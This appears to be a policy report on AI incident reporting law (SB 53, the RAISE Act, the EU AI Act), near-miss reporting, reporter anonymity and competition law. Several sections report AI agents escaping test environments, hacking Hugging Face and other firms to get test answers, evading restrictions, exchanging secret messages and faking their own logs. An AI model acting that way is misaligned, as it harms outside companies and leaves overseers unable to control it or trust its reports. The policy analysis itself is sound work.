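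Only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm. If a foreign intelligence service stole a leading model's weights, the theft alone would not be a critical safety incident, because nobody would have died or been injured yet.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report to the Office need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

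The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) uses the same definitions, and Illinois has adopted them in its SB 315. New York's original bill went further. According to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*, it covered incidents that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, and a spokesman for the bill's author said these could include events that had not yet led to harm. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes how a March 2026 amendment brought the law closer to California's.

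New York kept a shorter deadline. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), a developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after deciding that one has occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second condition stops a company from postponing the deadline by putting off its decision. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) also lets the state's new AI office consider additional reporting requirements, so the office might be able to ask about near misses without a new law.

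The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission without undue delay. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The general-purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they comply, adds more precise deadlines. The version published in July 2025 gives signatories two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment or a breach of fundamental-rights law.

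| | What a developer must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same four kinds | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious incidents | Without undue delay under the Act, 2 to 15 days under the code | In force, with enforcement powers since August 2026 |

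### Testing the definitions on the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. At a California legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office added that California's SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

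The agents carried out a cyberattack without human direction and evaded their developer's control, two of the routes to catastrophe that SB 53 lists. But the breach killed or injured no one and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the deception category could apply.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined each element of that category in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They found it unclear whether the agents had used deception, because public accounts in July did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The exception for evaluations probably did not help OpenAI, since the test was meant to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They considered materially increased catastrophic risk the hardest element to satisfy, because an intrusion with limited losses falls far short of mass casualties.

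Since they wrote, a late-August report by the research group METR has found that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. That makes deception much easier to argue, and Snow spoke before the report came out. Whether there was a catastrophic risk remains open. Arnold and Llerena's reading is reasonable, but so is the view that agents which escape and attack an outsider without instructions have demonstrated exactly the risk the law describes. When a definition allows both readings, the developer decides first which one applies, and it has every reason to choose the one that requires no report.

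Arnold and Llerena's more general criticism is that SB 53 requires a report only after it has been established that a model deceived its developer or that an event shows greater risk. Establishing either may take a long investigation, and a reporting duty is supposed to produce the information for that investigation.

The breach would probably have met the cybersecurity thresholds for significance. If Article 21 applied to OpenAI, the second condition would be the relevant one, because the agents broke into another organisation's systems and could have caused it considerable damage. OpenAI would then have had to give an early warning within 24 hours.

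Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, writes that the breach was also reportable under the AI Act but warns that future incidents may not be. An attack on another company's servers looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which the Code of Practice allows five days to report. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that, according to Commission officials, OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their respective incidents before these became public.

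Later cases show that the European reporting threshold is uncertain. OpenAI filed an incident report about agents that had taken over a German wiki, but did not formally report another security incident, known as RubyGems. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

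A test of relevance to others would have given the clearest answer. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Anthropic's models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests. In the formula, *p* was clearly not small, because other developers were running similar tests and had the same kind of failure. A prompt warning could have been very valuable to them, even though the damage to Hugging Face was modest.

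OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two AI laws in September 2026 that set up a system of independent audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

### Should near misses be compulsory?

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the research organisation GovAI, recommends extending compulsory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Kara's main evidence is that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies themselves and the companies their agents had breached, rather than from the reporting systems that several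 jurisdictions already had.

The German wiki is probably the best example of what such a rule might catch. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used the site as a noticeboard, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). They stored results and left tips for later agents, and some tried to get around their own restrictions or exploit flaws in the site. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents.

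Nobody was hurt, and the activity was presumably more of a nuisance than a loss to the wiki's owners. But it began about two months before the public learned of the attack on Hugging Face, and it showed that agents could coordinate on the open internet without their developer's permission. A report in May would have given other developers a reason to check their own test environments. It might not have prevented anything, since Mission Local reported that OpenAI itself had detected irregular activity in May, and the attack still happened.

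Arnold and Llerena would replace the harm test with one based on information. Companies would report whatever was most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced capabilities in biology or hacking, and failures of safety measures. This is close to a novelty threshold. The Hugging Face breach would plainly qualify, but each company would have to predict what would surprise other people. They suggest letting an agency refine the list by regulation, which would help.

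The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, argues in an issue brief written before the summer's incidents that voluntary channels are generally better suited to near misses, false positives and other warning signs, though it accepts that these can matter for safety. It argues that broad definitions would bring in so many reports that authorities would overlook the serious ones, and could also make companies share less with each other. It also says vague definitions would lead companies to report different things, so nobody could compare the results.

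The worry about volume is justified. A developer may run very many agents, and if every blocked attempt to leave a test environment counts as a near miss, there could quickly be more reports than any agency can read. The team in the earlier example did worse with 500 unsorted reports than with 30.

The argument for relying on voluntary channels is weaker. The Forum members' sharing agreement was more than a year old when the agents attacked Hugging Face. Members may have warned each other in private, but Anthropic and Meta publicly disclosed their own breakouts only after OpenAI did. The first company to admit an embarrassing failure takes a much larger risk than the second or third, and a purely voluntary system depends on someone being willing to go first.

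Older industries offer a way to combine the two approaches. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed reporting systems in nine American fields: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that few serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals require opposite designs. People will not volunteer their mistakes to a regulator that can fine them, but if reports never have consequences, nobody answers for the harm.

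They suggest that pursuing both goals may require separate systems. In aviation, for example, the Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, including pilots, flight attendants, air traffic controllers and technicians. Each group sees different things, so having more programmes gives a fuller picture.

Wei and Heim cite a study which estimated that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reached the agency's reporting systems. Most such collisions are nobody's fault, however, so a pilot loses little by reporting one. An AI company that reports an escaped agent is admitting that its own safeguards failed, so the rate of voluntary reporting would probably be much lower.

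For AI developers, the division might mean reporting serious incidents to an authority that can investigate and impose penalties, and near misses to a separate body that can do neither and passes on the lessons without naming the company. Kara instead proposes piloting "safe harbours" within the compulsory system, to protect companies that report early and candidly. Such protection could make a duty to report near misses tolerable, but companies would have to trust the authority to keep its promise after a scandal.

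Either arrangement still needs a threshold for near misses, and a useful one would depend on what prevented the harm. If a safeguard worked as designed, the event is routine and the company need only count it. If the company was saved by luck, or by a measure put in place for another reason, it should report the details, because other companies may not be so lucky. The rival bank would have to report the blocked intruder, since its firewall rule served an unrelated purpose. An AI developer would count the attempts that its test environment blocked, but would have to describe an escape that an engineer noticed by chance.

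The routine counts are also useful because a threshold applied to each event separately can miss a pattern. One strange login to the file-transfer software means little to any single bank, but the same login at all five on the same night probably means someone is looking for a way in. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise their reports and file some of them periodically, which would keep the burden low. CERT-EU already compiles quarterly anonymised figures that include near misses. If three AI developers reported a sharp rise in blocked escapes in the same quarter, the team could ask all three for details before any agent escaped.

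## Protecting the identity of the reporter

An AI developer that caught an escaped agent only by luck has information that would be useful to its competitors but embarrassing to share. It is more likely to share this information if competitors can't work out whose agent it was. The consent rule stops a response team from naming the developer without permission, but readers can often identify an unnamed source.

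A team can protect a source through confidentiality, anonymity or aggregation. Confidentiality means the team knows who sent the report and tells nobody else. Anonymity means even the team doesn't know. Aggregation means the team publishes only totals, such as the number of escapes in a quarter.

Whether a report is confidential or anonymous matters when it is incomplete. Suppose the bank's report about its intruder omits the version of the file-transfer software. If the report is confidential, the team can phone the bank and ask. The team can't do this with an anonymous report, nor can it rule out that a rival invented the report to waste everybody's time. A total, such as "two thefts this quarter", doesn't help the other banks work out how to stop the intruder.

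### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

The best-known confidential reporting system was created because a safety warning stayed inside one company. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, misunderstood an air traffic control clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountaintop. United told its own pilots, but no system existed for passing such a warning to other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake in the same place and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board.

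The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975 but soon decided that it would learn more if somebody else received the reports. It chose NASA, which has no power to fine a pilot or suspend a licence. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and the governing document, FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), describe how it handles a report:

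1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends in a form, nearly always electronically. An identification strip on the form carries the reporter's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Justice Department and the FAA. If it describes an accident, NASA sends it to the accident investigators and the FAA. In both cases the name stays on.
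3. If the report describes an urgent hazard, NASA removes the identifying details and alerts whoever can fix the problem, such as an airport with confusing taxiway markings.
4. The analysts combine reports about the same event and choose which ones to study in depth. They may phone a reporter to clear up a point.
5. NASA returns the strip to the reporter, stamped with the date, and keeps no copy. It deletes anything else that could identify the reporter or other people in the report, and destroys the original.
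6. The edited account goes into a public database, and some accounts also appear in a monthly newsletter.

The system is therefore confidential at first and becomes close to anonymous once the strip has gone back to the reporter. The promise of "complete reporter anonymity" on the form, reproduced in NASA (2021), is true only after the fifth step.

The strip also helps protect the pilot from penalties. A federal regulation bars the FAA from using an ASRS report to punish anyone, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. The FAA may still learn of the same mistake from another source, such as a radar record, and can formally find that the pilot broke the rules. However, it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, if the FAA has found no other violation by the pilot in the previous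 five years, and if the pilot can prove that he or she reported to NASA within ten days. The stamped strip is the proof, and only the pilot has it, so the pilot decides whether to reveal who made the report.

ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, though in February 2026 it received 8,846 and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 250 reports. By April 2026 it had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts in total. According to NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, the contract for processing the reports costs about $3 million a year, and ASRS is expected to receive about 126,000 reports a year. That is roughly $24 per report. The FAA wrote in 2021 that nobody had breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

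Airlines forward about 107,000 of the 126,000 reports from their own safety programmes, so most reports reach the employer before NASA. NASA notes in *ASRS Database Online* that it does not verify the reports. The database is good evidence that a hazard exists but poor evidence of how common it is, because nobody knows how many people do not report.

Wei and Heim call ASRS the gold standard of voluntary reporting but doubt that it would transfer easily to AI. A railway version, which NASA also runs, attracted only 23 of about 800 American railway companies, and some of those later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. They add that unions, which help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, hardly exist in the AI industry. A more basic difference is that ASRS protects individuals and was never meant to hide one company's identity from five others.

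### Why a small group is hard to hide in

A pilot who reports to ASRS is hard to identify because so many others report too. Airline and air taxi pilots alone sent 4,695 reports in February 2026. When six AI developers share incidents through a response team, each report can have come from only six companies, so its source is easier to guess.

Suppose the team circulates a warning that an agent escaped from one of six developers, without saying which. A developer that knows it is not the source has five candidates and, with no other information, gives each a 20% chance. Now suppose the warning also says that the agent got out through a particular kind of server for downloading software, which only two of the six use. An outsider who knows this still has two candidates, but each of those two developers can tell whether the report came from the other. A competitor with a similar set-up is therefore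 the most likely to identify the source, and it also has the most need of the warning.

Counting candidates understates the risk when the members differ in size. Suppose one developer runs half of all agent tests, the other five run a tenth each, and incidents occur in proportion to tests. Before reading any details, an outsider gives the large developer a 1/2 chance of being the source. If a detail then fits only the large developer and one small one, Bayes' rule compares their shares:

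0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 5/6.

The outsider is now about 83% sure that the report came from the large developer, even though one other developer is still a candidate. The four small developers that the detail doesn't fit are equally sure.

The calculation assumes that all six companies are equally likely to report an incident. If the large developer reports only one in five of its incidents and the small ones report all of theirs, its weight falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and an outsider has no reason to suspect one company over another. Outsiders are therefore more likely to suspect a company known for openness than one known for secrecy.

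Sometimes the small developer will be the source of a warning, and suspicion will fall on the large one. The large developer will want to deny the incident, but a truthful denial would leave the small developer as the only candidate. Members should therefore agree beforehand not to confirm or deny being the source of a warning, even when the rumour is false. This is a lot to ask of the large developer, which will face false suspicion most often and might reasonably prefer a system that names the source.

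### Making a report harder to trace

De-identifying a report takes more than deleting a name. NASA's analysts do it case by case, and NASA (2021) explains that the work requires operational expertise because they must protect people without losing the safety lesson. A response team faces the same problem and can address it in four main ways.

Delaying the warning can help protect the reporter's identity. If a developer suddenly halts its agent tests on Monday and a warning about agent tests appears on Tuesday, other members can tell who reported the incident. Waiting two weeks weakens the connection but leaves those members exposed in the meantime. In the earlier example of a warning worth $5 million to five organisations, suppose the danger is spread evenly over ten weeks. A two-week delay then loses a fifth of the value, or $1 million. The delay is worthwhile if it persuades a developer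 to report when it would otherwise have said nothing, but not if the details identify the developer anyway.

Generalising the details works better against a well-informed competitor. The team could write that agents can escape through any outside service the test environment is allowed to contact, instead of describing the download server. More developers fit this description, but the recipients' engineers then have to check every such service instead of one. The team could require that the details in a warning fit at least four of the six members. A recipient that fits the details can rule itself out, but would still have at least three candidates.

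The team has to apply this test to all the details together. Suppose one detail fits developers A, B, C and D, and another fits C, D, E and F. Each passes the test alone, but a warning containing both fits only C and D. The team also has to rewrite the account in its own words, because the reporter's vocabulary or the format of a log file can be as revealing as a fact.

Batching means holding several reports and releasing them together. If the team publishes once a quarter, readers can't easily match a report to a particular week, and if the team also mixes lessons from different reports, readers can't tell which details belong together. But reports arriving throughout the quarter would wait six or seven weeks on average, so batching suits lessons about how to design a test environment but not reports of an attack in progress. It also needs enough reports to mix, and six developers might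 send only one or two in a quiet quarter.

Finally, the team can publish the lesson in a broad advisory to hundreds of organisations, without saying whether it came from a member, an outside researcher or the team's own work. This could work well for the five banks, because many other companies might use the file-transfer software and any of them could have been the victim. It protects the AI developers much less if only six companies in the world run tests of that kind, because there are still only six candidates however many organisations receive the advisory. A broad advisory also reaches attackers, so the team has to leave out details that members could have used.

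### Joint statistics without a trusted team

All these methods depend on members trusting the team with the original report. Cryptography can reduce the need for that trust. *SCRAM* (de Castro, Lo and colleagues, 2020) describes a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that lets companies compute joint statistics about cyberattacks without showing their own figures to anyone, including the people who run the system.

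The companies first create a shared encryption key, and each keeps one part of the secret needed for decryption. Each company then encrypts its figures and sends them to a central server. The encryption is homomorphic, so the server can add up the encrypted figures without reading them. The server returns the encrypted total, which the companies can decrypt only if they all take part.

Six large companies joined the pilot. One computation measured how widely they had adopted 171 security measures. The other linked their financial losses from 49 incidents to the measures that had failed. The largest losses came from failures to stop malware, from communication over unauthorised network ports and from poor log management. A security chief could use these results to decide where to spend next year's budget. The companies would probably not have given each other their loss figures directly.

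SCRAM protects each company's inputs, but the result can still reveal information about them. Each company can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the combined losses of the other five. If all six lack a security measure, the total reveals that each of them lacks it. If the group repeats the computation after one company leaves, the change in the total may give a good idea of that company's figures.

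The system also can't detect whether a company has entered false numbers, and it answers only questions that the companies agreed on beforehand. The bank's rivals could use it to learn how much intrusions had cost the group, but not which setting blocks this intruder, because that fact is not a statistic and probably nobody thought to ask for it.

### Holding a report until another matches it

Some companies would report a failure if they knew that others had suffered it too. An information escrow stores a company's report and releases it only when a condition is met, such as a second company reporting the same failure. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposed the idea for situations where nobody wants to speak first, such as complaints of sexual harassment.

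Rajan, Qin and colleagues (2018), in *Callisto*, designed a version for reports of sexual assault in which even the operator can't read a report before it finds a match. The method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line but one does not. Applied to AI developers, it would work roughly as follows. Software turns the description of a failure into a line, say *y* = 7*x* + 4, and uses the 4 as the key that locks the report. A developer whose own number is 2 submits the locked report and the point (2, 18). Infinitely many lines pass through that point, so the operator can't find the key. If a developer whose number is 5 then reports the same failure, it submits (5, 39). The two points give the operator the line, the key and both reports. (The real system uses enormous numbers, and a separate server helps to compute the line so that the operator can't simply guess the description.)

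The method needs an exact match, but two developers will rarely describe a failure in the same words. In Callisto, reporters identify the same person, for instance by a social media account, whereas developers would need a shared list of failure types. If the categories are too narrow, real matches will go unnoticed, and if they are too broad, the escrow will release reports that have little in common.

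The greater drawback is that a report stays in escrow until a second developer reports the same failure. Suppose each of the other five developers has a 10% chance of suffering and reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, so about 59% of reports would never be released. The rest would be released only after a second developer had suffered a failure that a warning might have prevented. An escrow is therefore better suited to deciding when to reveal a source than to warning people. The team could send out the technical lesson at once and put only the companies' names and the embarrassing details in escrow. Two developers that had made the same mistake could then speak to each other openly.

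### Adding noise to a total

*Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) introduced differential privacy. Under this method, the publisher of a total first adds a random number to it, large enough that nobody can tell with confidence whether any particular company's data was included.

The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If two datasets differ only in one company's data, any published result may be at most e^ε times as likely with one as with the other, so a smaller ε gives more privacy. If each company contributes either 0 or 1 to a count, the publisher can meet this condition by adding random noise with an average size of 1/ε, drawn from a Laplace distribution (a sharply peaked bell-like curve).

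Suppose the team wants to publish how many of the six developers had an agent escape this quarter, and a competitor thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular developer did.

| ε | The competitor's 20% suspicion can rise to at most | Average error in the count | Chance that the count is off by more than 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22% | 10 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 2 | 61% |
| 1 | 40% | 1 | 37% |
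| 3 | 83% | 0.33 | 5% |

With strong protection, the noise is too large for the count to be useful. The true count is between zero and six, so always guessing three would be off by at most three, while the average error in the first row is ten. The team could cut off impossible results such as −8 or 14, but that wouldn't recover the lost information. With weak protection, the count is accurate, and the competitor can become fairly sure who had the incident.

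The size of the noise doesn't depend on the size of the group, so the method works well for large populations. If 2,000 out of 6,000 companies had an incident, an average error of ten would be half a percent of the count. For six developers the problem is worse than the table shows, because a team would probably want to count escapes instead of developers. If one developer could have up to 50 escapes in a quarter, the noise would have to be 50 times larger to hide that developer's contribution. Repeated releases also reduce privacy, because a competitor can compare them. Four quarterly counts with ε at 0.5 can together reveal as much as one count with ε at 2.

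### Employees who report

The bank's night-shift analyst, who noticed the odd download, needs protection from the bank itself rather than from the rivals the bank worries about. Wei and Heim report that fear of being identified, and of what might follow, is one of the main reasons individual reporters stay silent, even in systems that promise anonymity. Employees also hold back from using internal channels if a law requires the company to pass on their reports with names attached.

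An internal channel is usually the quickest way to get a fault fixed. California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to let staff who work on serious risks report dangers anonymously within the company, and to give the reporter monthly updates on the investigation. Anonymity is also harder to protect within a company when few people have access to the information reported. If only four people can read a test's logs, an anonymous report about those logs must have come from one of them.

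An internal channel also does not guarantee that anyone will act. In October 2026, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI about its treatment of safety staff. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), their letter cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

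Someone who gets no answer inside the company may want to report outside it, but the law protects only some external disclosures. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that ordinary American whistleblower laws cover people who report violations of the law, which is little help when the danger isn't illegal yet. It describes the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who in 2024 risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

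SB 53 goes further than ordinary whistleblower law by protecting reports of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. However, it covers only employees responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents, and it protects their reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company, but not to an outside research group.

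A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover current and former employees, as well as independent contractors, who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger to the public. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

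### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the outside research group that investigated the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

The dismissals followed a leak inquiry. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report, states that OpenAI's security staff then asked the three to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then chief scientist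 at Redwood Research, another safety group, and METR had hired him to help analyse the agents' logs. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in public and denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem was not limited to their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It also said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

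The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak says a manager told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared with Greenblatt a proposal on keeping models' reasoning visible, but says he had permission to discuss it and had removed company secrets first.

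Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has not said what information it accuses the three of mishandling, so nobody outside the company can check the charge. The researchers have been more specific in their denials, but they have an obvious interest in the outcome and can't prove that no leak took place. Both accounts could also be partly true, since a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who have annoyed it. The members of Congress asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal.

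The dismissals may discourage others from speaking up. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and comes from one side of the dispute. But the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because staff can't avoid a mistake that the company refuses to describe.

Hiding the reporter's name would not have helped Korbak, whose job was to be OpenAI's contact with METR. People in such roles need written rules on what they may say, to whom and through which channel. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes the passage of the researchers' open letter that asked for such rules. Anthropic set one in its own agreement with METR, telling staff to share information except in listed categories, such as the design of its models. Clear rules would also resolve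 the argument about disappearing messages, since Korbak calls using them basic security practice but an investigator could easily mistake it for concealment.

Before phoning an analyst at a bank, a response team should know whether the bank has authorised the analyst to answer its questions. If it hasn't, the analyst could lose their job for talking about an intruder.

### Accountability and follow-up

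Protecting a reporter can also protect a company that has behaved badly. If an AI developer's agents keep escaping because it refuses to pay for a secure test environment, its customers and the public have a strong interest in knowing its name. Wei and Heim also warn that anonymous reports may be less reliable and can be difficult or impossible to investigate further.

Following up on a report is difficult mostly when the reporter is anonymous. If the report is confidential instead, the team can call the reporter back, ask for the missing log file and check the account. ASRS can no longer do this once it returns the identification strip, which makes sense for a service that handles 10,000 reports a month and rarely needs to ask again. A team of six could keep the names for a year in a separate, locked file. A thief could steal that file or a court could demand it, but it would also let the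 team notice that the same developer has reported the same failure three times.

Accountability is harder to preserve when the reporter's identity is protected. The authorities lose nothing by protecting a company that would otherwise have stayed silent for fear of exposure. This is the usual defence of the protection, but some companies would have come forward under their own names. A better answer is to limit what the protection covers, as aviation does by excluding accidents, crimes and deliberate violations.

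Proposals for AI usually make a similar division. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, recommends compulsory disclosure of severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymised database modelled on ASRS. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes combining compulsory and voluntary reports with reports from the public, and adding an independent agency to investigate significant incidents. It warns against relying on voluntary reports alone, because doing so left gaps in American healthcare's incident records.

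This division works only if compulsory reporting covers the serious cases. Under SB 53, it did not cover the Hugging Face breach. If the law misses an incident of that size, the developer may report it only through a confidential channel, and the promise of secrecy then applies to the kind of event the public would want to know about. A response team could state in advance when its promise ends, for example when a developer reports the same serious failure for the third time without having repaired it. A developer expecting this might stop reporting after the second failure, so the team would do better to press for a repair after the first.

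## Competition law, liability and compelled disclosure

A court can order a response team to hand over the bank's report even if the team promised the bank secrecy. Competition law also restricts what rivals may tell each other, so the exchange itself may be unlawful.

### What rivals may tell each other

Competition law requires companies to set their prices and plans independently. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and exchanging information can be enough to break it. In 1969, the Supreme Court ruled against makers of cardboard boxes that had told each other, on request, what they had last charged a particular customer. They had not agreed to charge the same price, but the exchange tended to keep prices level.

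The competition-law risk depends largely on whether the information helps a rival predict how the company will compete. Suppose a bank that has been hacked tells four rivals which versions of its file-transfer software are unsafe, and adds that it will raise its payroll fee in March to pay for better security. The rivals need the version numbers to find the intruder, but knowing about the fee only helps them raise their own fees without fear of losing customers.

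| Information | Risk under competition law |
|---|---|
| The intruder's address, the unsafe versions, the setting that blocks the attack | Usually low |
| An account of how an AI agent escaped from a test | Usually low, but higher if it reveals what an unreleased model can do |
| Prices, costs and customers | High |
| The release date of a new model | High |
| How much computing capacity a developer will have next year | High |

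In 2014, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce federal competition law, issued a joint policy statement on sharing security information. The agencies explained that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Their statement covered indicators, threat signatures and defensive measures, not prices, output or strategic plans. Mondaq adds that the statement does not necessarily settle whether AI developers may coordinate on the pace of development, their models' capabilities or release dates.

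The statement still appears to reflect the government's policy. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, alluded to it during the 2026 debate about AI and said that any leading developer with a concern would get a meeting. The department was also reportedly considering updated guidance.

However, a policy statement only describes how the two agencies intend to enforce the law. A customer that suspects the banks of conspiring can still sue under American antitrust law and, if it wins, recover three times its loss. Even a remote risk of such a judgment can discourage sharing. In an earlier example, disclosure cost the reporter $2 million. If its lawyers see a one-in-a-thousand chance that a warning will lead to a $1 billion judgment, the expected cost rises to $3 million.

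A group can reduce this uncertainty by asking the Justice Department for a business review, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a planned arrangement. A review is too slow for a warning about an intruder who is already inside, so the five banks would need to submit their sharing rules before any incident.

The European Union has no antitrust exemption for security data. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. In 2009, in a case about five Dutch mobile operators that had discussed payments to their dealers, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a single meeting can be enough to establish a concerted practice. The NIS2 Directive requires member states to let companies exchange security information voluntarily, but according to its preamble, these arrangements should comply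 with competition rules. An exchange that restricts competition can still be lawful if it brings sufficient benefits and meets the treaty's other conditions. Companies have to assess this themselves and prove it if challenged.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

American companies have firmer protection under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. (Lawyers shorten its name to CISA 2015, but it is separate from CISA, the agency.) The Act exempts private companies from antitrust liability when they share threat indicators and defensive measures with each other for security purposes. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists further protections:

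- Companies are not liable for monitoring their own systems for security purposes.
- Freedom-of-information laws do not apply to the shared information.
- Sharing does not waive legal privilege or trade-secret protection.
- Federal agencies face limits on how they may use the information.

The Act also overrides conflicting state laws. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) describes this as critical to companies' confidence that sharing will not lead to legal action against them.

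The bank could rely on the Act to send its rivals the intruder's address and a description of the attack, because the American definition of an indicator is broad. But the Act protects the sharing, not the security failure behind it, so a business customer whose payroll files the intruder copied can still sue the bank for careless security.

Congress wrote the Act to last ten years and has since renewed it only for months at a time.

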